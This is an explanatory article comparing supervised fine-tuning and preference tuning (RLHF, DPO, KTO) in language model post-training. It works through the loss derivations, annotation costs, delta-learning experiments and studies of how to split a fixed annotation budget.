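# Combining a small supervised dataset with a larger preference dataset in language model post-training

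## What are the two kinds of data, and what does each training stage do with them?

Developers first pretrain a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which produces a base model. Post-training is everything they do to the base model afterwards to make it useful and well behaved. Much of it uses two kinds of data that people or other models produce for the purpose. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair, or comparison, is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one. Developers usually train the model on demonstrations first, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then on comparisons, which is called preference tuning.

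Demonstrations and comparisons both cost money, so a developer with a fixed annotation budget has to decide how to split it between them. The supervised share is the fraction of the budget spent on demonstrations. A popular approach keeps this share low, using a small, good set of demonstrations and then a larger set of comparisons. Whether this works better than spending the whole budget on one kind of data depends largely on what each training stage does to the model.

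Pretraining teaches a base model only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, treated the prompt as a question and replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

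### One prompt in both forms

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of gradient descent in two sentences (the example adapts one by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning). The two records might look like this:

| | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain gradient descent in two sentences. | Explain gradient descent in two sentences. |
| Good answer | Gradient descent lowers a function's value by taking repeated small steps in the direction of steepest fall. In machine learning the function is the model's error, and each step changes the model's weights slightly. | The same two sentences, marked "chosen" |
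| Other answer | None | A correct derivation that runs to a page, marked "rejected" |

The demonstration contains a good answer but doesn't show what makes it good, so a model that imitates it copies its length, tone and choice of facts together. The pair adds one piece of information, that for this prompt the short answer is better than this particular long one. As Raschka points out, the label doesn't make the chosen answer the only valid one or the rejected answer wrong, and in this example every line of the rejected answer is correct.

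### Supervised fine-tuning

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model π gives to that answer. The SFT loss, in the form that Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, use, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where the expectation is an average over the demonstrations. Training pushes this number down, which means pushing the probability of the demonstrated answers up. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41. Raise the middle one to 0.6 and the loss drops to 1.31.

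The loss rewards only high probability on these exact tokens in this order, and has no term for quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes it for treating an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error, and for pushing the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones.

In practice, the loss doesn't always match what people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after the first pass, which is the usual sign to stop, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving.

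### Learning from comparisons, the long way

A comparison can't be used directly in the SFT loss because it contains no single target. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons to learn a scoring function, then trains the model to produce responses that score highly.

The score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of a rater preferring answer *y_w* to answer *y_l* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

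$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. Typically they copy the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train this network so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)) over the pairs.

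In the second step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Beta controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

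Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the model's answers close to those the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores may be very unreliable for answers that are very different.

### DPO: the same goal without the reward model

RLHF works, but it requires training several large networks and generating new text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor text generation during training. The method follows from a short algebraic derivation.

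For any reward function, the objective above has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by an amount that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. *Z*(*x*) is the rescaling constant. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

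$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that mentions two language models and no reward model. Put the model in training in place of π*, fit it to the preference pairs in the same way as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

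$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here Δ(*y*) is log π_θ(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*), the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of the stage. Beta times that change is the answer's implied reward. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implied reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says that DPO recovers the RLHF solution "under certain conditions". In practice, the two methods can still produce different models, because basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs while RLHF keeps generating and scoring new answers.

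A worked example may help. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, Δ is 0 for both answers, and the loss on any pair is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or 0.693. Some steps later, suppose the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference (about 7 times as probable as before) and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3 (about a twentieth as probable). With beta at 0.1:

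$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$$

Only the gap of 5 affects the loss, which would still be 0.474 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6. DPO trains the model to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, but the chosen answer can become less probable in absolute terms. SFT, by contrast, trains the model only to make the demonstrated answer more probable.

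The size of each update depends on how wrong the model still is about a pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability of the wrong ordering under the implied rewards. In the example, that weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38. Pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one probability and lowered the other without the weight, a model meant to summarise Reddit posts produced the word "when" over and over.

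Beta determines how far the model must move from its reference to fit a preference pair. At 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.079, so the pair has little further effect on training. At 0.1, the gap would have to reach 25 for the same loss. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs only a good or bad label for each answer, because it compares the answer's implied reward with an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall.

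### How the first dataset gets into the second stage

In practice, the reference model in DPO is nearly always the SFT model, which is also where training starts, although the loss doesn't require this. Rafailov and colleagues used an existing SFT model when they had one. When they had none, as with a public set of dialogue comparisons from Anthropic, they made one by running SFT on the chosen answers and then ran DPO on the pairs. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, still describes the reference as an SFT model that starts out identical to the model in training. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) use the same two stages to compare a range of preference-tuning losses on equal terms, including some that originally merged the stages into one.

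The demonstrations therefore continue to influence the model after SFT, because preference tuning starts from the SFT model and the penalty keeps the tuned model close to it.

The formula for the optimal solution gives a sense of how strong the tie to the reference model is. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the better of two answers is 50 lower than for the worse one, which is only half a unit per token for answers of a hundred tokens. For the two to be equally likely at the optimum, the better answer's reward must be higher by 50 times beta, or 5 when beta is 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 5 means that raters prefer the better answer more than 99% of the time. With beta at 0.5, the lead would have to be 25, which is too large to establish from any realistic set of comparisons. Preference tuning is therefore good at choosing among answers that are already fairly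 likely under the reference model, but much worse at introducing an unlikely kind of answer. This is one reason it gives poor results when it starts from a base model with no SFT, which is known as the cold-start problem.

The third route is through the data, since developers often use the SFT model to write the answers that raters compare. Ouyang and colleagues produced most of their comparison data this way. Raschka argues for the practice because an SFT model writes plausible answers, so the raters' choices reflect real differences in quality. If every rejected answer is obviously broken, the pairs teach the model very little. He adds that the order of the stages is useful but not mathematically required, which the algebra above confirms.

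### Where the order came from

The two-stage order developed in work on summarization. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI started with Reddit posts that included the writers' own short summaries. They fine-tuned a model on these, used it to generate candidate summaries, paid people to compare them, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only the supervised stage.

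They had more demonstrations than comparisons, though, which is the reverse of the small-then-large recipe. After filtering, they had about 123,000 posts with summaries and about 65,000 comparisons. The demonstrations were plentiful because Reddit users had already written them for free.

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 in 2022, applied the method to instructions of every kind, and here contractors had to write the demonstrations. The preference dataset was now the larger one, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 13,000 for SFT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the preference dataset contains roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

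DPO arrived in May 2023 and kept the order of the stages but changed the training method used in the second. According to Lambert, it had little visible effect for some months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate than they had been using, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it standard in open post-training. Methods like LoRA had also been reducing the computing resources that experiments needed. *LoRA* (2021) describes freezing the pretrained weights and training small matrices added to each layer, which reduced the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA for more than a thousand training runs.

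According to Lambert, most of the current innovation is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and in the training of reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on its own answers, as in RLHF, but the score comes from checking whether the answer is right instead of from a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is a broader term that covers training on the model's own answers with either a checker or a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, one algorithm for this broader kind of training. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

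## Why write few demonstrations and collect many comparisons?

Choosing the better of two answers usually takes less work than writing a good one, so a given budget should buy more comparisons than demonstrations. This is the simplest argument for the recipe, and it is probably right, but published prices support it less than one might expect.

### Price

For their maths experiments in early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce both demonstrations and preference labels, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per label. At the price they quote, $2.50 per million tokens, that is about 920 tokens per demonstration and 440 per label, so demonstrations cost twice as much because they involved about twice as much text.

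The $0.0011 probably leaves out the cost of generating the answers, which a version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote and GPT-4o only scored. This changes little, because running an 8B model is cheap. A less obvious cost is the 1,000 demonstrations on which the researchers had first fine-tuned that Llama model to give it some mathematical ability. Even the runs that spent the whole budget on comparisons used data that depended on them. The demonstrations cost $2.30 at GPT-4o's price, but would cost $1,000 at a dollar each from human writers.

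Raghavendra and colleagues cite separate estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human comparison, and conclude that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. Those estimates give a lower range of 0.75 to 1.5 times, so a demonstration could be cheaper than a comparison. Their appendix also applies the $0.50 to $1.00 to human annotation in general, so it may not be a price for writing full answers.

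Expert writing is expensive. In late 2025 Mercor, a company that hires people to produce training data, cut pay on a large project for Meta from $21 to $16 an hour, while a poet working on emotional expression could earn about $150 an hour. If a specialist paid $150 an hour needs twenty minutes to write an answer and four minutes to compare two, a demonstration costs $50 and a comparison costs $10. These timings are invented, but at the same hourly rate, the cost ratio depends on how much longer writing takes than judging. Writing a short poem may take much longer than comparing two, but finding the flaw in one of two long proofs could take as long as writing another proof.

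Machine labels vary in price too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of labelling Tülu 3's preference data with GPT-4o at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. That is 3.7 cents per prompt, more than thirty times what Raghavendra and colleagues paid per label and sixteen times what they paid per demonstration. The tasks differ, so these ratios are rough, but they show that a comparison doesn't always cost half as much as a demonstration.

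### Diminishing returns

A modest price advantage would matter more if extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how quickly the gains shrink. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on datasets of increasing size, up to 10,000 demonstrations, and found that accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of demonstrations *D*:

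$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The curve gives 35% accuracy at 100 demonstrations, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the size of the training set. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 1.4 points per hundred demonstrations, and going from 1,000 to 7,500 adds about 0.2. Doubling the accuracy would take roughly 200 times as much data. The fitted values of *b* give the following gains for the same model on each task:

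| Task | Relative gain from twice the data | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 9% | 35% |
| Multi-step factual questions | 9% | 34% |
| Instruction following, harder training prompts | 6% | 21% |
| Instruction following, general training prompts | 3% | 12% |
| Coding | 3% | 10% |

These curves summarise results from a handful of dataset sizes and can't hold at every size. They give zero accuracy at zero demonstrations, where a base model already gets some questions right, and accuracy above 100% with enough demonstrations.

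Additional demonstrations keep helping, but by smaller amounts. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx had GPT-4o classify the models' errors by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 demonstrations, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. A hundred demonstrations may therefore be enough to fix the format of answers but far too few to improve the reasoning.

They took this as evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training only selects a style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) responds to such criticism by making the hypothesis more precise. It measures the length of the shortest program needed to get strong performance on a task from a given model. In its tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, much shorter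 programs could achieve the same strong performance after post-training. On this view, thousands of maths demonstrations might mostly make an existing ability easier to reach. That would explain the slow gains, but they would still take just as many demonstrations.

The choice between collecting more demonstrations and more comparisons depends on which would add more at the time the developer chooses. Shrinking gains from additional demonstrations don't by themselves favour comparisons, because the gains from comparisons may be shrinking too.

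For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's developers started with millions of public demonstrations, then replaced them with a much smaller set commissioned from vendors and got better results. They stopped after collecting 27,540 of these. By then they had compared 180 of the human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often as good. They moved the annotation effort to comparisons and eventually collected about 1.4 million, or 51 for every commissioned demonstration, and the reward model was still improving with more data.

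Meta based the decision on a close reading of a small sample, not on a controlled test of two budgets. It also argued that even good annotators vary in quality, so a model that imitates them learns their worst answers along with their best. It added that imitation is limited by the skill of the best writers, whereas people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could write neither.

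### Learning from two weak answers

If comparisons escape that ceiling, a model should be able to improve from a pair in which both answers are worse than its own. Geng and colleagues tested this. They hypothesized that the quality difference between the two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even when imitating the better answer would make it worse.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. They then trained 3B and 8B Llama models on the remaining data. The 8B model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, while using DPO instead, on pairs with the same chosen answers, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and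 rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

A more artificial experiment isolates the effect. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which wrote 5.9 on average, on answers with known numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
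| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference had almost no effect, so the gain came from the difference within each pair and not from DPO itself. The 81 headings also show a risk of training on pairs. The model turned nearly every word into a heading because more headings were better in the pairs, and nothing in them indicated how many would be too many. A demonstration with six headings would have included an example of a sensible number.

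The effect was much smaller with ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from the weaker 3B model. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

The large-scale test started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The original preference data for that model came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o chose among their answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct write every rejected one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they didn't have the pairs labelled. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks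 from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data.

A lead of 0.4 points is best read as a tie, but the tie is notable because the new recipe needed no GPT-4o labels and only about 6% of the computation for generating answers. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the same pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a similar average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the recipe and 54.8 with its original preference data.

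The "weak" 3B Qwen model matched the student on average (57.5 against 57.2) but scored 63.1 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where the student scored 31.2. Some of the improvement in maths could therefore have come from answers better than the student's own. The pairs from Llama models give clearer evidence that the student can learn from models no better than itself. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0, and training the student to prefer its answers to those of a 1B model raised the student's score to 81.5. Another dataset used chosen answers from a Qwen model that averaged 11.4 points below the student, and training on it still improved the student by 2.1 points.

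Geng and colleagues then built 21 preference datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen model sizes. Performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped only until they were about as good as the student's own. SFT on the same models' answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Still, DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

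That last result is the most relevant to the budget, because it compares more demonstrations with new comparisons for a model that has already had some SFT. The student had already trained on demonstrations from people and from GPT-4o, which probably left less for further SFT to add. Every student in these experiments had already had some instruction training, so the results support collecting comparisons after demonstrations, but they don't show that a base model could skip the demonstrations.

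Not every delta helps. Pairing answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. During that training, the probabilities of both answers fell, which DPO allows. Geng and colleagues suspect the student was learning to avoid both kinds of answer, even though both were much better than its own.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which a model is just a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one, θ\*. Write θ_c for the better teacher and θ_r for the worse, both with length one. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels moves it, on average, along θ_c − θ_r. The part of that movement that points towards the correct direction is

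$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*)$$

which is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, however poor both may be. Teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference is 0.28. A student with 80% accuracy has a cosine of 0.81, and imitating even the better teacher would tend to pull it back. Learning from the difference can push it forward, provided that the teachers' other errors don't reinforce its own. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve this student.

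The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, which in a high-dimensional space makes them nearly unrelated to the student's. But language models train on much of the same text, so they may well share mistakes. Training also has to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Meta argued that annotators can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about models, which may need fewer examples to learn to judge answers than to learn to write them.

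Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF usually does better in practice than direct training on the comparisons. The reward model learns only from those comparisons, so using it to score new answers can't add any information about what people want. They prove that the two methods produce the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

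To find out why, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version with DPO directly on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the language model, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the number of human comparisons.

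Their explanation assumes that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, and that the network can learn simpler rules from fewer examples. If both hold, the reward model finds a simple rule quickly. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the ways of writing that are best under some simple rule, while DPO on fixed pairs has to search all ways of writing.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries were two words long, which leaves little to plan, the reward model added about one percentage point. It added nothing when they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference. Judging a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. These are good tests, but both use summarisation and small models,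 and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The argument also supports a narrower claim than the recipe, because the advantage comes from training a reward model and generating new answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't have this advantage. Swamy and colleagues point to similar results for reward models that learn from demonstrations, so the argument is as much about how to use data as about which kind to collect. For a developer who uses DPO, only the claim about annotators still applies.

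The value of comparisons also depends on annotators judging the right thing. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general chat demonstrations and another on 1,000 maths demonstrations. The chat model got 14.7% of GSM8K answers right, and the maths model got 46.5%. When asked which response was better, GPT-4o chose the chat model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. Labels from GPT-4o would have been cheap and easy to collect in large numbers, but most would have been harmful for maths.

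### Why demonstrations come first

The strongest formal result about order comes from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to learn a person's preferences from a few demonstrations and a series of questions about which of several movements is better. They observe that the answer to a two-option question conveys at most one bit of information. A demonstration can convey much more. Even the three-token answer in the earlier SFT example, to which the model gave a probability of 0.09, would take about 3.5 bits to specify.

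Much of the information in a demonstration may be irrelevant or wrong. The wording of an answer is partly accidental, and Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. But demonstrations can supply facts and other things that a choice between two existing answers cannot. When Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its knowledge cutoff, its accuracy on questions that combined an event with another fact rose from 12% to 37%.

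Bıyık and colleagues therefore use demonstrations to form a rough belief about the person's reward function and comparisons to refine it. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had introduced the method a year earlier, and describe the demonstrations as a coarse prior that reduces the range of questions worth asking. The robot picks each question to maximise its expected information gain:

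$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\right]$$

Here ω stands for what the person wants and *H* for uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer, and the second is small when the person can answer confidently. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour makes the second term large, because the person can't tell the options apart. Pairs without a clear delta in Geng and colleagues' experiments are uninformative for much the same reason.

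Their theorem says that asking the questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. Write *D* for the demonstrations, *q*\* for the answers to questions that the robot chose after seeing them, and *q̃* for the answers to questions that it chose without them. Then

$$I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q^* \mid D) \;\geq\; I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; \tilde{q} \mid D)$$

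Demonstrations are equally useful whenever they are collected, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen them. This follows directly for a single question, but for a long series it depends on choosing the best next question each time. The paper acknowledges that this strategy has no guarantee when questions are chosen by information gain.

The theorem assumes that the person is exponentially more likely to demonstrate better movements, and that the robot chooses its own questions. The method also treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. None of this describes DPO on a dataset that somebody else collected. If the comparisons are fixed in advance, they and the demonstrations contain the same total information in either order, so the theorem gives no reason to put demonstrations first. It applies better when developers fine-tune on demonstrations, sample answers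 from the resulting model and pay people to compare them, because the demonstrations then influence which answers the annotators compare.

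## How should a fixed annotation budget be divided?

A team that puts demonstrations first must still decide how many to buy. The most direct evidence comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who divided a fixed budget in five ways, trained a model on each division and compared the results. They repeated this for four tasks, six models and budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

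### How the sweep worked

In the study's scenario, a developer wants to improve a base model at one task and has plenty of prompts but no labelled data. Each example the developer buys is either a demonstration or a comparison. The share of demonstrations is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. With a budget of 10,000 examples and a share of 0.25, the model trains on 2,500 demonstrations with SFT and then on 7,500 comparisons with DPO. A share of 1 means SFT alone, and a share of 0 means DPO directly on the base model.

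In their main sweep, Raghavendra and colleagues measure the budget by the number of examples, which treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. They chose this measure because AI companies rarely disclose what they pay human annotators, and the price of machine annotation changes quickly.

Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two base models from 2024. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran the sweep on four smaller models from the same families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were as follows:

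| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Reddit users' own summaries | People's choices between two summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to the reference, on 500 posts |
| Helpfulness | The best-rated answer to each prompt in Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets | The best-rated answer against the worst-rated | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's answer to the reference, on 500 prompts |
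| Following instructions | Tülu 3 demonstrations with precise instructions | Tülu 3 pairs of the same type | IFEval, an automatic check of whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit |
| Grade-school maths | GPT-4o's correct solutions to GSM8K problems | Two answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on the GSM8K test |

No prompt appeared in both stages, because reusing prompts had weakened the results in early experiments. Within each task, either people annotated the data for both stages or a machine did, so that changing the supervised share would not also change the type of annotator.

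For maths, this match is only partial, because each demonstration gave the student a strong model's solution, while each preference pair gave it only a strong model's judgement of two weaker solutions. This gives maths demonstrations an advantage, but the setup is realistic because hiring an expert to write solutions differs from hiring one to judge them in the same way.

### Results by budget

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, giving comparisons a larger share worked best, and Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three comparisons for each demonstration. Using only comparisons did badly, especially in maths. Replacing DPO with KTO produced a similar pattern.

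Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that combining the stages is beneficial above 10,000 examples. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the best split depends on the task and the model, so there is no sharp crossover at 1,000.

On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a supervised share of 25% did about as well as 20,000 with a share of 75%. The smaller set has 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger has 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. At the GPT-4o prices paid for the maths data, the smaller set would cost $7 and the larger $40.

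The larger set has more of both kinds of data, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain why it did no better. Either the additional 13,750 demonstrations added almost nothing for a model that already had 1,250, or they left the model less able to learn from the comparisons. Either way, the number of demonstrations seems to matter more than the ratio. A developer with enough demonstrations should spend the rest of the budget on comparisons, so the supervised share falls as the budget grows.

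The maths part of this result is harder to interpret. Wang, Verma and colleagues reran the same grid in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) and counted only about 7,500 maths demonstrations, one for each GSM8K training problem. A set of 15,000 would need second solutions to many of those problems. That is possible, since Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o write several solutions to each problem, but a model probably learns less from a second solution than from a new problem.

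### Why small budgets favour demonstrations

A model can learn the whole form of a good answer from a few hundred demonstrations, but it can't learn very much from a few hundred comparisons, which provide one bit or less each. Bıyık and colleagues found something similar in simulated robot tasks. They had a robot ask a simulated person 15 questions about their preferences, with or without one demonstration, and repeated this 100 times with different preferences. Without the demonstration, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted was significantly worse, and the gap was largest after only a few questions. However, the demonstration didn't replace any of the questions, so this wasn't a test of a fixed budget.

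The training settings may also explain some of SFT's advantage at small budgets. Raghavendra and colleagues trained for two passes over the data in batches of 16, with a learning rate for DPO one tenth of the rate for SFT. With 1,000 examples, 25% of them for SFT, the model gets about 94 DPO updates at the lower rate, compared with 1,875 when 20,000 examples are split the same way. Using all 1,000 examples for SFT gives the model 125 updates at the higher rate. DPO may therefore have had too little training at small budgets. A developer with 750 pairs could make more passes over them or raise the learning rate, but the sweep doesn't show how well that would work.

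Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the threshold depends on the training settings. They used learning rates five times lower in both stages and, for most tasks, a single pass over the data. Below 5,000 examples, their curves were so noisy that the ranking of the shares changed from one budget to the next, so they left those budgets out of their main analysis. The figure of 1,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one training setup.

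Smaller experiments since then have also found that a few hundred preference pairs add little after SFT. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. They used at most 131 poems for SFT and between 65 and 325 pairs for DPO, and DPO improved little on SFT.

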